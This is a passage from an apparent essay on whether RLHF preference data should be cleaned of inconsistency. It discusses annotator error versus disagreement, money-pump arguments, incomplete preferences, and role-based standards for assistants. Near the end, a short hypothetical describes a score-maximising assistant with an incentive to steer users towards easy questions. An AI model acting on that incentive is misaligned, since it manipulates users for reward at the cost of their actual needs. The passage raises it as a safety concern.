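However, the guidelines can remove disagreement as well as error. They specified which qualities annotators should look for in each case, so two people who would have chosen differently by their own standards might give the same answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. They also say that not all the discarded pairs were wrong and they didn't verify the reversed labels closely.

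The benchmarks can't settle the matter, since several of them test whether a model finds a correct answer. Better results on mathematics are good evidence that cleaning removed errors about mathematics, but they don't show how it affected comparisons of tone. Even a benchmark of real human choices gives little information if it counts only correct predictions. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response. A model that gives that response a 60% chance of winning and a model that gives it 95% both predict the majority's choice, so they are each right 60% of the time. But the first model's average log loss is 0.67 and the second's is 1.23, because the second is far too confident.

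Higher accuracy doesn't always produce a better chatbot. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) collected labels for which of two preferences was stronger and used them to set how far apart the reward model's scores for two answers should be. Giving every comparison equal representation raised accuracy by about eight percentage points over the nearest baseline, but the model got more of the weak preferences right at the expense of the strong ones. Sampling that gave strong preferences more influence led to lower accuracy but better generated answers. A filter that improves accuracy on near ties may therefore do little for users.

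Developers cannot avoid the question by removing only careless annotators, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most annotators varied less than chance would predict, but their consistency ranged gradually from high to low, with no separate group of bad annotators. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, since two cases on the same theme can deserve different judgements.

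Votes from a small panel can't distinguish error from disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, notes that when two of three annotators outvote the third, the third may have misread the post or may apply a different standard. Suppose everyone shares one view but makes a mistake 20% of the time. Panels of three will then disagree on 48% of posts, just as they would if nobody made mistakes but 20% of people held the opposite view.

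Asking the same people again would distinguish these explanations. Someone who dissented would give the same answer only 20% of the time in the first case, but every time in the second. A developer could apply this test to a random sample of the labels that a filter removes or reverses. The original annotators would judge the pairs again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier choices but with access to fact-checking tools. If most of them switched to the filter's label, the filter would mainly be correcting errors. If most repeated their original choice, it would mainly be removing disagreement, or mistakes that the tools failed to correct.

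The test requires a record of who gave each label, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping for preference data in general. With that record, a developer could also train one reward model on the filtered data and one on the original data, then compare their losses on new votes from the annotators whom the filter most often overruled. The model trained on filtered data should predict these votes better too if the filter removed errors, but it would predict them worse if the filter removed disagreement, even if its accuracy on majority labels went up.

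## Whether a person's wants ought to be consistent

Many of the methods described so far replace contradictory preferences with consistent ones. That would be easier to defend if holding contradictory preferences were a mistake. Many philosophers and economists think it is, and their best-known argument is that other people can get someone with cyclic preferences to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start.

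### A priced trade around a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who has three possible contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B, and B to C, because the more prestigious post in each pair pays only a little less. But they prefer C to A because C pays a lot more. The professor is following the same rule as the flat-hunter, with prestige and salary in place of price and size.

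The professor starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor now has A again and is $60 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the dean can start it again.

A professor who knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers can avoid the trap by working backwards. They would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave them with A after paying $60 in total. They prefer C to A, so they stop after the first swap and keep C, having paid $20.

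Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which works on people who look ahead. The professor holds A and knows the whole plan in advance:

1. The dean offers to end the discussion for $20, leaving the professor with A.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B free of charge.
3. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers to exchange A for C free of charge.

Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all three leaves the professor with A. At the last offer they would take C, because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first is a choice between B and A less $20, so they pay $20 to keep A, which they could have kept for free. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence can push the loss above $1 million, provided that small changes in money don't alter the person's preferences.

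Working backwards usually involves predicting what someone would do after making a mistake, and it is odd to assume that a person who has just chosen irrationally will choose rationally next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with sequences like the one above, in which the rational choice at every step ends the offers. If the professor could reach the last offer without making a mistake, they would take C. But then refusing B would have been a mistake, so they can't reach the last offer without making one. By the same reasoning, they can't reach the second offer without a mistake either.

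### The premises

Gustafsson's argument against cycles has six premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Someone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- People should predict their own later choices and take them into account, at least while they have made no mistakes.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open.
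- The sequence of offers is possible.
- If a set of preferences forces someone to be irrational in any possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that, in practice, the effort of being perfectly consistent can outweigh the benefit. For many utility functions, nobody could compute a fully consistent set of choices in a reasonable time.

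The professor might try refusing every trade. In the original pump, the premise about small payments rules this out, because someone who wouldn't pay a cent to swap A for C hardly prefers C. In the later sequence the swaps are free, so refusing every trade means turning down C at the last offer, when C costs nothing and no more offers will follow. The only possible reason to do that is the professor's earlier decision to refuse.

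The fourth premise excludes that reason. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that this amounts to assuming people have no memory. Strictly, the professor can remember everything under this premise, but the past gives them no reason to refuse C.

Gustafsson considers six ways of sticking to a plan and rejects them all. If the professor refuses C while still preferring it, all things considered, they act against their own preference, which he regards as irrational. If adopting the plan makes them stop preferring C to A, they avoid the money pump only because their preferences are no longer cyclic. A more promising defence is that the professor cares about keeping plans and so prefers "A and keeping my plan" to "C and breaking it". Gustafsson replies that the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and that caring about the plan for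 its own sake is like caring about money already spent.

He acknowledges that this reply limits what people can rationally want, which a purely formal theory of choice wouldn't do. His case against cycles therefore depends partly on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Someone who values keeping their resolutions could reasonably disagree, but they would have to live by that value, and the professor in the original story doesn't.

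Other critics accept that cyclic preferences are exploitable but question what follows from that. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) compares the cyclic trader with a gambler who can foresee how their probabilities will change. For example, suppose a gambler gives a team a 50% chance of winning but knows that after a few drinks they will give it 80%. A bookmaker can pay them 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins, then sell it back after the drinks for 80 cents. The gambler is certain to lose 30 cents, although nothing is wrong with their sober estimate.

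In another version of the argument, there are no trades. Someone with cyclic preferences supposedly can't settle on any of three options offered together, because for each option there is another they prefer. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that this assumes preferences between pairs determine what a person would choose from all three. The professor might easily choose B when offered all three contracts at once, and comparing the contracts in pairs can't show whether they would.

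### Acting for someone whose preferences are cyclic

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the professor ought to give up at least one of the three preferences, not which one. An outsider who picks one to drop and calls the result the professor's real ranking needs some other justification.

An outsider acting for the professor does have a reason to avoid trading in a cycle. An AI system that negotiates with the dean shouldn't pay for three swaps and end up with the original contract. It can avoid this by asking the professor to choose from all three contracts, or by accepting one and stopping. Neither requires the system to attribute a utility function to the professor.

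The distinction is clearer for a group. In the running example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but every annotator has a consistent ranking, so the money-pump argument gives none of them a reason to change their mind. A developer who follows every majority can still waste money. If changing a chatbot's standard answer costs $1,000, switching from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B costs $3,000 and achieves nothing. Settling on any one answer would prevent this, so avoiding waste is not a reason to choose A in particular, even though A has the highest fitted score.

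### When neither option is better

A utility function also requires completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone choosing between careers in law and art judges neither better. If they were indifferent, any improvement to one career should make them prefer it. But when the law firm adds $500 to the salary, they prefer the better-paid legal career to the original one, yet still don't prefer it to art. They can't have been indifferent, so none of the usual three descriptions (better, worse or equal) fits.

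This is the small-improvement argument. Messerli and Reuter present a version with the same two careers, adapted from Joseph Raz. Raz took the pattern as evidence that some options are incomparable. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), objects that this conclusion assumes two things can compare only as better, worse or equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, called parity. Boot sides with Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options incomparable only when no positive relation of value holds between them, so options on a par would be incommensurable but still comparable.

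Some philosophers give less radical explanations, such as that one career is better but the person doesn't know which, or that the word "better" is too vague to settle the case. In a later essay, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness. When Messerli and Reuter tested such cases on ordinary people, most gave answers with this pattern, but in some cases they didn't regard the options as incomparable, which fits parity or rough equality better.

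If one career really is better and the person can't tell which, a utility function could still be correct. Under the other explanations, any utility function adds a precise comparison that isn't in the person's preferences.

### What a forced choice records

An annotator could be in the same position when choosing between a blunt reply and a gentle one, if correcting a typo in the blunt reply improves it but doesn't settle the choice. Most annotation tools would make them choose anyway. Suppose we ask the person choosing a career about each pair many times. They choose the better-paid legal career over the original one 95% of the time, and choose art half the time when it is one of the options. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the following predictions.

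| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law over original law | 95% | 79% |
| Better-paid law over art | 50% | 66% |
| Art over original law | 50% | 66% |

No set of scores could match all three percentages. The model could reproduce both even splits only if art had the same score as each legal career. The two legal careers would then have equal scores, and the model would predict 50% for a choice that goes one way 95% of the time. The best fit spreads the error over all three pairs, with scores of 0.66 for better-paid law, 0 for art and −0.66 for the original legal career.

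Policy training then magnifies a gap that the person never expressed. At $\beta=0.1$, a system that started with equal probabilities would recommend better-paid law about 750 times as often as art, and art about 750 times as often as the original legal career.

A divided group could produce the same percentages if half its members ranked art first, half ranked it last, and everyone preferred the higher salary apart from occasional slips. To tell the two cases apart, a developer could let annotators answer that they can't compare the options, and keep those answers instead of discarding them as Christiano and colleagues did.

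### Whether people have to make up their minds

The same careers can illustrate a money pump for incomplete preferences. The person holds the better-paid legal post and swaps it for art, which they don't consider worse. They then swap art for the original, lower-paid legal post, which they don't consider worse than art, and so have given up $500 a year and gained nothing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple defence, which is to never accept an option worse than one already turned down. The person would then refuse the second swap. In an online discussion, Gustafsson replies that someone holding art has no reason to rule out the original legal post, because the better-paid one is no longer available. His argument against the professor's plan used the same premise, that only the options still open matter.

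The premise is harder to accept here. The professor had to turn down a contract they preferred to stick to their plan, but the person choosing a career only has to let an earlier decision settle a choice between options they can't rank. Gustafsson agrees that his objection to acting against one's own preference doesn't apply in this case. His money pump for incomplete preferences also requires a more complicated sequence of offers and several more premises. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case against cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness.

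### The rational agent inside

Economists who advise governments face a problem much like the developer's. People's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant, so the economists can't judge a policy just by whether it gives people what they choose. Many try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a layer of psychology that distorts its choices. The error view of annotators likewise treats each person as having a real utility function that noise or bias obscures.

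Suppose an annotator compares a long answer with a short one and prefers whichever appears first. Better reasoning could correct a misread sentence or a false belief, but logic doesn't determine how much detail someone should want, so the choice might still depend on the order after every correction. In that case, the annotator has no preference independent of order for a developer to recover.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by treating rationality as a requirement on how preferences fit together, rather than as a process in someone's head. This answers the psychological objection, but it leaves open which consistent preferences to choose when several fit the person's choices equally well. Armstrong's procedure for synthesising a utility function needs many default rules for much the same reason.

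According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, some of the main approaches infer what is good for a person using the principle that irrelevant context shouldn't affect it, while others use the principle that the person's own choices decide it. If an annotator's choice depends on the order of the answers, a developer can't fully respect both principles.

Infante and colleagues' criticism undermines the usual reason for overruling people's choices but provides no score to train on. It is also weaker when the mistake is factual. An annotator who approves a medical answer after misreading the dose would presumably want the developer to correct the label, whether or not we think people have an inner rational agent.

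### Keeping only unreversed choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a standard under which, roughly, $x$ is better than $y$ for a person only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. This standard requires no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents as an advantage.

The judge described earlier prefers a plain answer to a middling one, the middling one to a technical one, and the technical one to the plain one. If the judge picks the plain answer when shown all three, Bernheim and Rangel would keep the first two comparisons, because the judge never chooses the middling answer when the plain one is available, or the technical answer when the middling one is available. They would drop the third, because the judge has chosen the plain answer while the technical one was available.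 This removes the cycle but leaves the plain and technical answers unranked against each other.

This standard works for any cycle, as long as the person sometimes chooses from all the options in it. If each option were unambiguously worse than another, the person could never choose any of them from the full set. But annotators usually see only pairs. The judge would then make the same three choices every time, and the cycle would remain. A developer who wants to use the standard therefore has to show annotators more than two responses at once.

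For the person choosing a career, the standard gives a sensible answer if they always take the higher salary. It ranks better-paid law above the original legal career and leaves art unranked against both. But it leaves many pairs unranked. Every pair in the running example has votes on both sides, so the standard would rank none of them if we treated the annotators as one person.

Careless errors cause the same problem. Someone who picks the better response 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so twenty times in a row, so collecting more answers would remove more comparisons. But Bernheim and Rangel's standard keeps errors that people repeat, such as when an annotator always picks the longer answer because they mistake length for accuracy.

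Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion is "not universally discerning" and allow for refinements. A developer might exclude choices by annotators who had misread a response, or ignore rare reversals. Both changes would make the criterion more useful, but they would require the developer to judge which choices were mistakes, and the original criterion was meant to avoid such judgements.

### Standards for a role instead of a utility

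Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health, and that a utility function records the result without the reasons. A utility function also requires that people can always trade one value against another. Someone deciding whether to leave a democracy where they risk severe poverty for a secure life without political freedom may have no rate at which they would trade freedom for security.

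A single score can work for narrow tasks. People buying groceries usually know how much extra they would pay for better quality, and people planning a journey can weigh time against comfort. Problems arise when a developer applies such scores to a general assistant that helps someone over a long period and in many parts of their life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI assistants to standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. When a person finds two careers hard to compare, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects the values behind their requests but may refuse requests that would harm others. Annotators already apply something like these standards when a developer asks them which response follows the instructions better. On this view, their answers are evidence about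 what makes a good response, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

Incomplete preferences might even make an AI system safer. Suppose an assistant earns a score of 4 for helping with a difficult essay and 9 for looking up a fact. If it maximises its total score over time, it has an incentive to steer users towards simple questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that ranks outcomes within each sequence of requests but has no preference between different sequences. This would remove the incentive, but they add that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

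A defender of utility functions can reply that first reactions are the wrong test. After seeing their own cycle, the professor might decide that salary matters less than they thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest giving more weight to choices that people make after longer deliberation. But they also note that a person's starting principles can conflict without either defeating the other, which leaves several defensible conclusions. A change in preference also need not correct a mistake, as when someone takes up an art form and comes to love it. Developers could test how far reflection helps by showing annotators their own cycles, asking them to revise a judgement, and repeating this some weeks later. Reflection is settling the conflict if annotators change the same judgement each time, but only removing the cycle if they change different ones.

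Standards can conflict as well. An honest opinion of a friend's poem may be unkind, and a helpful answer about chemicals may be dangerous. If a developer weights three standards at 40%, 40% and 20%, and those standards rank three responses as the annotators in the running example do, the same cycle returns. Negotiation lets people argue about such conflicts openly before training, but someone still has to decide what the system does when the agreed standards conflict.

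An assistant has to respond in some way even when the user's preferences are incomplete. For example, a user may be unable to rank a career in law against one in art. If they have left the choice to the assistant and an application is due at midnight, declining to choose means missing the deadline. More often, the user asks for advice, and the assistant can explain how the careers differ and leave the decision to them. A developer can train it to do this with an ordinary reward model that scores the explanation above a recommendation of either career. Those scores would rank the responses completely and consistently without ranking the careers.
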